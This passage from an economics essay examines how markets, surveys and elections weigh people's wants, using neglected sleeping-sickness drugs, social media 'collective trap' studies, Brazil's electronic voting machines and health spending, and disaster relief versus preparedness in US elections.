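Patients' purchases did not fund the better treatments that followed. In 2009 DNDi and its partners introduced a combination of eflornithine and nifurtimox, an existing drug for another parasitic disease, which cut the number of infusions from 56 to 14. In 2018 European regulators gave a favourable opinion on fexinidazole, a ten-day course of pills that DNDi developed with Sanofi, which had absorbed Aventis.

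Treatment with acoziborole takes only three pills, swallowed in a single dose. DNDi and Sanofi developed the drug with money from several funders, including the Gates Foundation, according to NPR's *A new drug could be the beginning of the end* (2026). AP's *New sleeping sickness pill gets nod* (2026) reports that more than 95% of about 200 patients in a study were considered cured 18 months later, and that Sanofi has promised to donate the doses. The Democratic Republic of Congo registered the drug in June 2026. By November, trainers were preparing 150 health workers in two provinces to use it, according to allAfrica's *150 prestataires de santé formés au déploiement d'un nouveau traitement* (2026).

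### Why equal need produces unequal demand

The most a person will pay for something is roughly the welfare she expects from it, divided by the welfare that one more dollar would otherwise bring her:

willingness to pay ≈ Δu / λ

Here Δu is the gain in welfare and λ is the value of a dollar to her. Economists often assume that λ = y^(−η), where y is her income and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a person with 100 times the income will pay 100 times as much for the same gain. The formula suits small purchases, but a poor patient who needs a life-saving drug soon reaches the limit of what she can borrow or sell, however badly she wants to live.

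The two welfare theorems, economists' best-known results in favour of markets, don't identify a fair distribution. According to the first, competitive markets produce an efficient outcome, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing, provided that people can trade everything that matters to them and their choices don't spill over onto others. According to the second, markets could reach any efficient outcome if someone first redistributed wealth in the right way, though this requires further assumptions that large fixed costs violate. An economy in which the patients die and the cream sells might well be efficient, because switching the factory to medicine would cost its owners money.

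Sleeping sickness also fails the test on spillovers, because flies pick up the parasite from infected people and curing one patient protects her neighbours. Her willingness to pay leaves out most of what the cure is worth to them. Part of the case for subsidising the drug therefore holds even if you don't object to inequality.

In cost-benefit analysis, officials can correct for wealth with *distributional weights*. They multiply each person's willingness to pay by the value of a dollar to that person, which recovers Δu. Suppose a factory can make one batch of either medicine or cream. The figures are invented, and η is 1.

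| | Medicine | Cream |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Income of each | $500 | $50,000 |
| Most each would pay | $100 | $50 |
| Total willingness to pay | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost of the batch | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Net benefit, unweighted | −$100,000 | $300,000 |
| Weight on each buyer's dollar | 100 | 1 |
| Net benefit, weighted | $9.8 million | $300,000 |

Each patient gains 200 times as much welfare as each cream buyer but offers only twice as much money. The weighted row assumes that people on $50,000 bear the cost. The size of the result depends heavily on η, and raising η to 1.3 increases the weight on a patient's dollar to about 400. In this example, the medicine ranks above the cream for any η above about 0.35.

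The British and American governments treat weights differently. The UK Treasury's Green Book, its manual for appraising public spending, allows them where a policy's effects differ by income and suggests an η of 1.3. A pound to a household on half the median income then counts as about £2.46. Analysts should also show the unweighted result. In 2023 the US budget office revised Circular A-4, its guidance on regulation, to let agencies use weights, with an η of 1.4. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to bring back the 2003 version, under which agencies describe who gains and who loses but normally add up the dollars unweighted. Both governments mainly count effects on their own residents, so their weights would have done little for a patient in southern Sudan.

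### Small groups and fixed costs

Poverty was only part of the patients' difficulty. In *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), the economist Joel Waldfogel argued that when a product costs a lot to develop, whether a person can buy it depends on how many other people want it. Suppose a product costs $1 million to develop and almost nothing per copy, and each buyer would pay $20. A group of 80,000 people who want one version would bring a firm $1.6 million, so they get their product. A group of 20,000 who want a different version would bring in only $400,000, so they get nothing, much as they would if the two groups had voted. Unlike in an ordinary vote, the smaller group could still get its product if each member would pay $60, but people with little money can't afford to.

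Waldfogel's evidence came largely from American radio. In cities with more Black residents, stations broadcast more of the formats that Black listeners favoured, and those residents listened more. A larger white population did not benefit them in this way. He and Frank Lichtenberg found a similar pattern in medicine, where people with rarer conditions were less likely to have a drug to take.

Buchanan allowed an exception when he contrasted buying with voting, and Waldfogel's evidence gives more weight to it. Fixed costs also make sleeping-sickness drugs harder for a market to supply as control of the disease improves. Fewer than 600 cases are reported a year, so the market would be tiny even if the patients were well off. Ebikeme notes that drug plants normally work in tonnes and that few are set up to make a drug in kilograms.

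Data on research across many diseases fit the same explanation. Pedrique and colleagues found in 2013 that only 37 of the 850 new drugs and vaccines registered between 2000 and 2011 were for neglected diseases, which made up 11% of the global disease burden. Røttingen and colleagues estimated the same year that these diseases received about 1% of all health research spending. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article, Schmallenbach and colleagues compared 8.6 million research publications with the burden of disease. They found that the mismatch had roughly halved in two decades, mostly because infectious diseases had declined and not because researchers had changed subject. Publications are only a loose proxy for money, and a perfect match with burden isn't obviously the right goal, since some diseases are much easier to make progress on than others.

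### What profit paid for, and how the repairs have worked

Defenders of the price system can fairly reply that charities would have had less to work with if firms had not been searching for profitable drugs. Merrell funded eflornithine because it hoped to sell a cancer drug, and Steverding (2010), in *The development of drugs for treatment of sleeping sickness*, writes that it became a treatment for this disease "largely by accident". Similarly, DNDi's partners found the prototype of acoziborole in the chemical library of a commercial firm, Anacor Pharmaceuticals.

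The reply is weaker on eflornithine's return. The cream gave companies a reason to make the ingredient again, but they had no commercial reason to turn it into injections for patients in Congo. MSF attributes the supply of injections to years of pressure, which worked partly because the cream made the companies' position embarrassing. Patients with an equally neglected disease whose drug had no cosmetic use might have waited longer.

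A second defence is to leave prices alone and change who has money. In the invented example, a patient will spend up to a fifth of her income on a course that costs $200 to make, so she needs $1,000 a year to buy it. Giving all 1,000 patients another $500 would cost $500,000, compared with $200,000 for handing out the medicine. But after paying for her treatment, each patient would have $300 of the extra money left to spend on whatever she needed most.

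Cash transfers have worked well in trials. Walker and colleagues reported in 2025 that giving about $1,000 to poor households in rural Kenya cut infant deaths by nearly half. The effect was largest near clinics with doctors, where there was already care to buy. The larger obstacle is that no government taxes the rich on one continent to help the poor on another. In 2024 the main donor countries gave 0.33% of their national income in aid.

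Funders can also make an *advance market commitment*, agreeing beforehand to pay a set price for a product if it meets a standard and poor countries want it. This offers a firm a paying customer and reassures it that buyers won't force its price down once it has built the factory. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion this way for vaccines against pneumococcus, a major cause of pneumonia. Firms received a bonus on early doses in return for agreeing to sell later doses for no more than $3.50 each.

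Michael Kremer, an early advocate of the idea, and two co-authors reported in 2020 that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average about five years faster than it did for rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. That comparison is suggestive, though the two vaccines differ in other ways. The first two suppliers, Pfizer and GSK, were well advanced in developing their vaccines before the scheme began, so the scheme is better evidence that a commitment can expand supply than that it can prompt an invention. MSF complained that too much of the money went to those two firms.

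Priority review vouchers cost taxpayers less. Since 2007, a company that wins American approval for a drug against a listed tropical disease has received a voucher for a faster review of any other drug, which it can use or sell. Vouchers have sold for between $67.5 million and $350 million. The company earns the voucher on approval, even if patients never get the drug or other countries already use it. Knight Therapeutics earned one in 2014 for miltefosine, a leishmaniasis drug that India had approved 12 years before, and sold it for $125 million. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office found few studies of the vouchers. Those studies showed little or no effect on drug development, although companies the office interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions. When the FDA approved fexinidazole in 2021, DNDi received a voucher and agreed to share the proceeds with Sanofi.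 By then, DNDi's donors had paid for most of the work on the drug.

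## Social media apps that many users wish did not exist

Drug companies stopped making a drug that sleeping-sickness patients needed, whereas social media companies may be profiting from products that many of their own users wish did not exist. Instagram and TikTok are free, and advertisers pay for users' attention, so the companies earn more when people spend longer on the apps. Economists normally assume that people who spend hours a day on a product get a lot out of it.

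In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested that assumption on American college students. They asked students how much money they would want to stop using an app, and then how they would feel if everyone else on campus stopped too.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

The researchers recruited students online in the summer of 2023. They dropped people who failed attention checks or twice rejected their own answers, which left 371 users and 336 non-users of TikTok, and 235 users and 25 non-users of Instagram. Another 272 students answered the same questions about navigation apps such as Google Maps. The students were 21 years old on average, and about two-thirds were women.

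The survey first offered each student money to switch off their own account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on the app. It lowered the offer after a yes and raised it after a no until it had narrowed the student's price to a $20 range. A computer would later draw a payment at random, and a student selected for the study would receive it if it was above their price. Overstating their price could therefore make students miss a payment they would have accepted, but could never raise the payment.

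The second question was the same, except that the researchers would also have asked all the other participating students at the university to leave in exchange for money. In the third, the student chose for everyone, either keeping things as they were or having all participating students, including themselves, switch off their accounts. Students who chose the mass exit were then offered money to keep the accounts running, and the researchers recorded how much they would turn down. The last two rows of the table come from a separate question, with no money attached, reported in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

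| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users wanted if others had been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would give up to have everyone leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would give up money to have everyone leave | 60% | 46% |
| Users who would prefer a world without the app | 33% | 57% |
| All respondents who would prefer a world without the app | 57% | 58% |

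Non-users felt more strongly. About 83% of people not on TikTok would give up money to get everyone else off it, and the published averages imply that they would give up about $64 each.

Most TikTok users wanted their campus off the app for a month, but only a third wanted a world without it. Among Instagram users, 54% preferred to keep everyone on, so a vote would have kept the app. But adding up their dollar valuations would have closed it, because on average they valued having everyone off at $6. That average comes from 235 people whose answers could run past $200 in either direction, so it is probably hard to distinguish from zero.

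The researchers asked users who wished an app did not exist why they still used it. The most common answer was fear of missing out, given by 76% of the Instagram group and 40% of the TikTok group. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction. Only 5% of respondents wanted a world without navigation apps, so the students were not simply hostile to phones or technology companies.

### The harm that consumer surplus leaves out

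Economists usually measure a product's benefit by *consumer surplus*, the value people place on having it minus what they pay. Let u(1, X) be a student's welfare when she uses the app and a share X of other people do too, and let u(0, X) be her welfare when they use it and she doesn't. If life without the app counts as zero, then for a free app:

consumer surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of the app's existence = u(1, X) − u(0, 0) = u(1, X)

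For the average TikTok user, the first figure is $55 and the second is −$24, so u(0, X) is −$79. Being the only one off TikTok would leave her $79 worse off than if TikTok did not exist, and using it recovers $55 of that loss. The ordinary measure treats people without a product as unaffected by it, so it counts the $55 as a benefit. It also counts zero for non-users, even though they had the strongest preference in this experiment for the app not to exist.

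In *Non-User Externalities*, Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues (2026) argue that this harm differs from pollution because people can escape it by joining the app that causes it, whereas people living beside a factory can't escape the smoke by opening another factory. When a student who feels left out joins the app, life becomes a little lonelier for whoever is still off it. The harm therefore brings in new users, and a company can gain customers by making it more unpleasant to stay away. They point out that TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without accounts.

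Other products may work the same way. In a survey of 500 Americans reported in a 2023 draft, Bursztyn and colleagues found that 44% of people who had bought luxury brands would prefer a world without them.

A student who wants a campus where nobody uses Instagram cannot show this through her purchases, because nobody sells that option. She is in much the same position as Buchanan's drinker who votes for prohibition. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media. If it succeeds, the market will have provided part of what she wants. The company also gives these researchers a financial interest in the idea.

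### Doubts about the dollar figures

Survey valuations of free products can be very inconsistent. In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, Sunstein (2026) reports that the median Facebook user in a national sample of Americans would pay $5 a month to keep it but would want $99 a month to give it up. People often demand about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, but here the ratio was about twenty. Sunstein suspects that many low answers were protests against being charged for something that had always been free. He thinks high answers may be unreliable too, because people who imagine selling something tend not to think about what else the money could buy.

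His criticism makes the $55 and the $24 hard to take literally, and the −$79 contains the errors in both. It is less of a problem for the finding that many users wanted everyone off the app, because the first choice in that part of the survey offered the student no money either way. The gap between buying and selling prices therefore could not have produced that finding.

However, the mass exit would happen only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and the company that supplied the sample had, on average, about 7% of them registered. A student who realized how unlikely the exit was could have used the question just to complain. But Instagram respondents put the chance of reaching the target at 45% on average, and Bursztyn and colleagues found that those who thought it more likely were more eager to have everyone leave, which is some evidence that students were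 not just complaining. The researchers also promised to pay the other students whatever they needed to leave, so a generous student might have chosen the mass exit for their sake, but the same promise applied to the navigation apps, which students on average still wanted to keep.

Selection bias is a more serious problem. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% preferred a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who took part. Weighting the two groups by size gives an overall share of about 47%, which is still high for a product that people choose to use.

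### What happened to people who left

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow recruited 2,743 Facebook users, who wanted a median of $100 to stay off the site for a month. They paid a random half of those who would accept less than $102 to deactivate their accounts. As Sunstein recounts, the people who left became happier, more satisfied with their lives, less anxious and less depressed, and the improvement was about 25–40% as large as the usual improvement from therapy. They also knew less about politics. Yet they still wanted a median of about $86 to stay off for another month.

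Perhaps the participants anchored on their earlier answer, or valued news and contact with friends enough to put up with feeling slightly worse. People care about more than mood, so the trial does not prove that they were wrong to want Facebook back.

Larger trials found smaller gains from leaving social media. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, compared people who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 American election with people who left for only the first week. They found that the longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users, which would move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 52nd percentile. Facebook users over 35 gained most, and the Instagram gains were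 mainly among women aged 18 to 24, according to NDTV's *36,000 People Quit Social Media For Six Weeks. Here's What Researchers Found*.

These small effects do not show what would happen if everybody left. Felton (2026) stresses that such trials usually take one person off a platform while her friends stay on. In the notation above, the researchers compare u(1, X) with u(0, X) and never observe u(0, 0).

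The trials raise a difficulty for the idea of a trap. The students expected to be much worse off if they left alone, but people who left alone in the trials felt slightly better. If students exaggerate what they would miss, part of the trap is a mistaken belief, and some of them could get out just by trying life without the app. Bursztyn and his colleagues allow for this possibility. However, in the 2020 trial, spending a month away barely lowered the amount people wanted to be paid for a second month.

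Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. *Deactivation Experiment* (2025), from New York University's research centre CSMaP, describes plans for a global trial after pilots with 894 people in three countries.

### Habit, self-control and the ranking of posts

Some people would like to use an app less, regardless of what their friends do. In the 2023 draft of the collective-trap study, 35% of TikTok users and 30% of Instagram users ranked "only I deactivate" above both everyone leaving and nobody leaving, even though they could have deactivated their own accounts at any time for free.

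Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song measured self-control problems in *Digital Addiction* (2022), a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some were given the option to limit their own future screen time, which a person with perfect self-control would have little reason to do. This group cut its time on social media and similar apps by about 16%. Others were paid to cut back for three weeks and continued to use the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. The researchers fitted a model to both results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, though this figure depends on the model.

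The companies also decide what people see in their apps. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking system picked with the latest posts users would otherwise have seen. The system picked posts it predicted people would engage with, and these were angrier and more hostile to political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it picked. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger, but may have increased the number of posts that agreed with users' existing views.

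What people say they want is also an imperfect guide to their welfare. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen users a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments for six weeks. The users' anxiety and depression symptoms worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the researchers suggest loneliness as one possible reason. This is a single working paper with 664 desktop users, but it suggests that reducing unpleasant content doesn't necessarily make people better off.

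### The inversion problem

Each of these studies needed more than a record of what people did. In a 2024 article, Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan called inferring what a person wants from their behaviour the *inversion problem*. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a smart pantry that records a man eating Doritos whenever they are there. He may love them or wish that somebody would stop buying them.

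More data of the same kind won't help, as a simple model shows. Suppose the chance that a user opens a video is s(v + m), where s is the logistic function used earlier for rater labels, v is how much she would want to watch it on reflection, and m is how strongly she is tempted in the moment. A user with v = 2 and m = 0 opens the video 88% of the time, and so does a user with v = −1 and m = 3. From a million more clicks by either user, we could learn only that v + m equals 2.

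To separate the two, a researcher has to change m without changing v. She might ask users which videos they want to watch the next day. If the momentary pull has no effect a day ahead, the first user still picks the video 88% of the time and the second only 27%. The screen-time limits in *Digital Addiction* used the same idea. But she cannot confirm from the clicks that the momentary pull has no effect a day ahead, so she has to assume it.

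*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) builds such assumptions into a computer model, which infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and bias toward immediate rewards. Even then, a few actions often fit several explanations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes the stronger claim that the same behaviour could come from someone who pursues her goals perfectly, someone with the opposite goals who fails every time, or someone with no goals who follows a routine. The simplest explanation isn't reliably the right one, so an analyst must also use some outside knowledge of what people are like.

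Rater labels have the same weakness. A tired contractor's choice looks the same as a careful one, and a thumbs-up looks the same whether the chatbot user is rewarding a useful answer or a flattering one.

### Galbraith and Hayek on learned wants

Economists argued about whether markets create the wants they serve long before social media existed. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith pointed out that the case for producing more goods rests on how urgently people want them. If producers create those wants through advertising, and neighbours create them by example, then production only satisfies wants that it created. He concluded that rich societies make too many private goods and neglect public ones.

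Hayek replied in 1961 that the conclusion doesn't follow. People are born wanting food, shelter and sex, and learn nearly everything else from others. Nobody would want novels or symphonies if no one had written any, but that does not make literature or music worthless. A producer can try to influence consumers' tastes, but so can its competitors and the people around each consumer, and none of them can dictate the result.

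The navigation apps support Hayek's argument that whether a want is learned is a poor test of whether satisfying it benefits people. People learn to want turn-by-turn directions, yet almost nobody wishes the apps did not exist.

Instagram comes closer to Galbraith's account, because the app's popularity creates the discomfort that using it relieves. But the pressure in the experiment came from other students, and none of these studies measured how much of it the companies had deliberately produced. Hayek's reply is a weak defense of the apps, because he was defending tastes that people are content to have, and many of these students would have given up money to have themselves and their peers off the apps. Competition between producers may not help, since Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that splitting social media among more platforms would by itself make the trap easier to escape.

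## Voting machines and health spending in Brazil

In an election, people can choose for everyone at once, which the students who wanted their whole campus off Instagram could not do through their own accounts. Elections are also meant to give each adult the same weight, whereas a sleeping-sickness patient's demand counted only to the extent that she could pay. But a vote has weight only if officials can count it. In Brazil's state legislature elections, when voting was on paper, at least a quarter of the people who turned out cast votes that did not count for anyone, mostly by mistake. The Princeton economist Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, studied what changed when electronic machines allowed most of those votes to count.

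### The paper ballot and the machine

A voter with a paper ballot had to write a candidate's name or five-digit number, with only written instructions to help. In São Paulo, 1,265 candidates stood for the state legislature in 1998, too many to list or picture on a ballot. In the 1991 census, 23% of Brazilian adults reported that they could not read or write a simple note. Officials discarded any vote that was blank or matched no candidate.

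The machine has a small screen and a keypad like a telephone's. The voter types a number, sees the candidate's name, party and photograph, and confirms the choice or starts again. If the number matches no candidate, a warning appears. Brazil's electoral authority wanted the machines mainly to make counting faster and cheaper, and their chief designer called the fall in invalid votes "a surprise".

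### Why a shortage of machines helped the researcher

The manufacturer could not make enough machines for the whole country in time for the 1998 election, so the authority sent them to municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters, and smaller ones kept paper ballots. A town with 41,000 voters is much like a town with 40,000, so a sudden jump in valid votes at the threshold probably comes from the machines. The authority announced the threshold in 1998 but used 1996 voter rolls, which left towns no chance to adjust their numbers.

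At the threshold, valid votes rose from 78% to about 90% of those cast. Turnout did not jump, and neither did valid votes in 1994, when everyone used paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines. The gain was about 15 percentage points in municipalities with above-median illiteracy and 9 points in the rest, which suggests that most of the additional valid votes came from less educated people. Parties further to the left also gained slightly, but this result becomes too imprecise to rely on when Fujiwara includes only the municipalities closest to the threshold.

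Health spending required a different comparison, because state governments set their budgets for towns on both sides of the line. Every state had switched completely by 2002, but states with many large municipalities made most of the switch in 1998. If S is the share of a state's voters who live above the threshold, then:

rise in machine use, 1994 to 1998 = S

rise in machine use, 1998 to 2002 = 1 − S

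A state with S = 0.8 made four-fifths of its switch to voting machines in 1998, and a state with S = 0.2 made a fifth. If the machines raised health spending, spending should have risen more in the first state under the legislature elected in 1998, and more in the second state under the next one. Fujiwara found this pattern. Any other explanation has to involve something that favoured high-S states for four years and then low-S states, switching when the legislature changed.

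The table shows his estimates of the effects of moving a whole state from paper ballots to voting machines. An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome | Average | Effect (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid votes, as a share of votes cast | 82.9% | +10.2 | 1.7 |
| Health care, as a share of the state budget | 9.9% | +3.4 | 0.8 |
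| Less educated mothers with seven or more prenatal visits | 36.2% | +6.9 | 4.0 |
| Low-weight births to less educated mothers | 7.7% | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| More educated mothers with seven or more prenatal visits | 56.9% | +3.1 | 1.9 |
| Low-weight births to more educated mothers | 6.3% | +0.2 | 0.5 |

Health's share of spending rose by about a third of its average over eight years, and low-weight births to mothers who had not completed primary school fell by about 7%. Richer Brazilians often use private doctors, so they had less to gain from public clinics.

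Several checks support the result on spending. Municipal governments also pay for health care but hold their elections in different years, and their health spending did not follow the pattern. State income, poverty and inequality did not follow it either. In periods when the voting method stayed the same, S did not predict changes in state health spending.

The evidence on prenatal visits is weaker. Adding controls for income, inequality, poverty and population makes the estimate much more precise, but it falls to 3.3 points when Fujiwara drops the four states that used machines everywhere in 1998. With only 27 states, a few unusual ones can change the estimate a lot.

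Total state spending did not clearly change as health spending rose, and the only budget category that detectably shrank was "administration and planning". Fujiwara could not tell whether governments had cut waste or cancelled useful projects, so he does not claim that the machines made Brazilians better off overall.

### How counting changes policy

Politicians answer to the votes that officials count. A change in who is counted can therefore change policy while everybody's preferences stay the same, just as a developer could alter a reward model by hiring different raters. Suppose a share a of the existing valid votes comes from people who want more spending on clinics, and a share b of the new ones does. If new votes make up a fraction f of the enlarged total, then:

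support among counted votes = a + f(b − a)

At the Brazilian threshold, f was about 13% (the 12 extra points out of 90). If a is 48% and b is 65%, support rises from 48% to just over 50%, which turns a minority into a majority without anyone changing their mind. If b is also 48%, support stays at 48% however many new votes are counted.

This arithmetic explains the direction of the change in Brazil better than its size. In a 2013 survey that Fujiwara cites, 51% of the poorest Brazilians named better health care as a government priority, compared with 40% of the richest. That 11-point gap would move overall support by only about 1.4 points, which seems small compared with a one-third rise in the health share. But the survey came after the increase and did not measure how much each group cared. Legislators could also try to win voters in a chosen area by amending the budget to pay for a team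 of doctors and nurses there. Fujiwara does not separate the effect of politicians changing their behaviour from the effect of voters electing different politicians.

The machines may also have affected electoral fraud and the distribution of votes among candidates. *Free or fair elections?* (2020) reports that they stopped officials from adding votes to the tally sheets after polling closed but made illegal repeat voting more attractive. Registered voters increased faster in municipalities with machines, which may be a sign of such fraud, but Fujiwara found no jump in registration at the threshold and little evidence of fraud. *Free or fair elections?* also reports that giving low-income voters more weight does not necessarily raise public spending. This is compatible with Fujiwara's main result, a shift in spending toward health without a clear rise in the total. In *Winners and Losers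 of the Ballot*, Schneider and Senters found that the machines concentrated votes on viable candidates in the 1998 races for executive office.

*Voting Technology, Franchise Extension, and the Political Budget Cycle*, a working paper on Brazilian legislatures, provides further support. It links greater participation to higher health spending and finds that this spending peaks as elections approach, as one would expect if politicians were using it to win votes.

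### Women's suffrage and compulsory voting

American women gained the vote state by state between 1869 and 1920. The economist Grant Miller used the differences in timing to study the effects of women's suffrage in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008). He found that legislators changed how they voted almost immediately and that local public health spending rose sharply. Fujiwara gives Miller's figures for health spending as a 36% rise within a year and 81% after five years. The money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns, soon after scientists learned how germs spread disease. Child mortality fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year.

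Women's suffrage changed the electorate more than Brazil's voting machines did. Earlier research cited by Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018) found that voting among adults rose by 40%, which makes f about 29%. Women had also led the hygiene campaigns before they could vote, so politicians had a good idea of what many of them wanted. Politicians later reversed some of the early gains, perhaps because women turned out not to vote as a bloc (Morgan-Collins, 2018).

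Austria's nine states introduced and repealed compulsory voting at different times. In *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending*, Hoffman, León and Lombardi (2015) compared the states' elections from 1949 to 2010. They found that the laws raised turnout from about 80% to 90%, even though officials almost never fined anyone. Between 15% and 30% of the additional voters cast invalid ballots, so new valid votes made up perhaps 8–10% of the total, not far below the Brazilian figure. Yet they found no significant change in party vote shares, in total state spending or in how states divided it.

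The Austrian and Brazilian cases probably differ in the formula's b − a term. The researchers' survey data suggest that compulsory voting raised turnout by about 15 points among Austrians with no party preference, but by only 3 or 4 points among those who leaned toward a main party. It also seemed to have more effect on poorer people and on people with little interest in politics. Poverty alone apparently did not make the new voters choose differently. Brazil's rescued votes, by contrast, came from people who had gone to the polls and tried to choose somebody, though voting was compulsory for most of them.

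Austria's states also had less room to respond. The federal government collects over 95% of taxes, and about half of what it passes to the states is reserved for particular purposes. The states still divided their budgets quite differently from one another, so these limits probably explain only part of the null result.

In other countries, higher turnout can move policy either way. Hoffman and colleagues describe a Swiss study by Roland Hodler, Simon Luechinger and Alois Stutzer, who found that postal voting brought in less educated and less informed voters and reduced welfare spending by 4–7%. They suggest that such voters are easier to sway with campaign advertising paid for by lobbies. In Australia, Anthony Fowler found in 2013 that compulsory voting raised turnout by 24 points and the Labor Party's vote share by 7–10 points. Predicting the effect of higher turnout therefore requires evidence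 about who would start voting and how they would vote.

### Who votes in the United States

According to the U.S. Census Bureau (2025), 65.3% of American citizens of voting age voted in the 2024 presidential election. Turnout was 82.5% among those with an advanced degree and just over half among those whose education ended with high school. Nearly three-quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with just under half of those aged 18 to 24. In both comparisons, the higher-turnout group cast over one and a half times as many votes per person. Pew Research Center found that richer Americans also voted at higher rates than poorer ones in the same election.

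In 2015 President Obama suggested that universal voting would "completely change the political map of this country". Which party would benefit is less predictable than it once seemed. Pew found that people who had not voted in the previous presidential election favoured the Democrats in 2016 and 2020, but Donald Trump won more of them in 2024.

### Equal ballots and unequal influence

Even if everyone voted, some people could have more influence through donations, lobbying or personal contacts. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 proposed changes to American policy from 1981 to 2002, found polls showing how support varied with income, and checked whether the government adopted each proposal within four years.

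Support among middle-income people, taken alone, predicted fairly well whether the government adopted a proposal. Gilens and Page then added support among people at the 90th percentile of income and the positions of major interest groups. The coefficient for middle-income support fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the coefficients for affluent people and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. The government adopted about 18% of proposals that a fifth of affluent people favoured and about 45% of those that four-fifths favoured. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence.

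The word "independent" matters because middle and high earners usually want the same things. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.78, so the estimate depends heavily on the minority of proposals that divided them. In 2015 Omar Bashir used simulations to show that the method tends to understate the influence of people in the middle. Two years later, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reported that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they differed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Chance alone could easily produce a gap that size in so few cases.

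Gilens and Page replied that many of those 185 disagreements were trivial, with one group slightly above 50% support and the other slightly below. In Gilens's earlier analysis of proposals where support differed by at least 10 points, policy followed the affluent and bore almost no relation to what middle-income people wanted. This is a good answer to the 53% figure, which counts narrow and wide splits equally, but it does not fully answer Bashir. The whole model also explained only about 7% of the variation in which proposals passed.

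Even in the critics' own analysis, by Branham and his colleagues, proposals that only poor people supported passed about 19% of the time, roughly half the rate for proposals that only rich people or only middle-income people supported.

Comparing polls with laws also cannot show who influenced whom, since officials and affluent citizens may reach the same view independently. The Brazilian study avoids this problem because the machines changed one group's share of the votes counted for reasons unrelated to its opinions.

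Research outside the United States generally finds that policy follows the opinions of richer citizens more closely, though the size of the gap varies. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, a 2024 article by Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell, compared opinion with policy across Europe. Ruben Mathisen found in 2023 that policy in Norway also follows affluent citizens more closely. Private donations play a much smaller part in Norwegian politics than in American politics, so campaign money cannot be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is that legislators in most countries are better educated and better paid than the people who elect them.

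## Disaster relief and disaster prevention in American elections

Voters can only reward a government for results they notice. A family notices a cheque that arrives after a flood but may not notice a levee that holds, because the street looks the same as it did before the storm. Political scientists call judging a government by its record when voting *retrospective voting*. Natural disasters are a useful test of it because governments can spend money before or after them.

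### What voters rewarded

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched county results from the five American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with federal spending in the three years before each election. They sorted federal programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. They then compared each county with itself over time, allowing for disaster damage, national swings and the county's previous vote for the president's party.

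From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per resident, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

The table separates payments to individuals from spending on shared goods, such as clearing debris. It converts the published estimates into the effect of raising each kind of spending from $1 to $10 per resident.

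| Spending | Change in vote share (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Relief paid to individuals | +0.89 | 0.22 |
| Relief spent on shared goods | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| Preparedness paid to individuals | −0.22 | 0.88 |
| Preparedness spent on shared goods | −0.17 | 0.15 |

Preparedness did reduce damage. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. That 1% cost $6.7 million and prevented about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. The protection continues in later cycles, but they assumed that it wears out by 6% a year and that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere. Over four years, these assumptions divide the benefit by about 1.26 and 1.17. Adding up all future cycles gives:

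7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ 15.5

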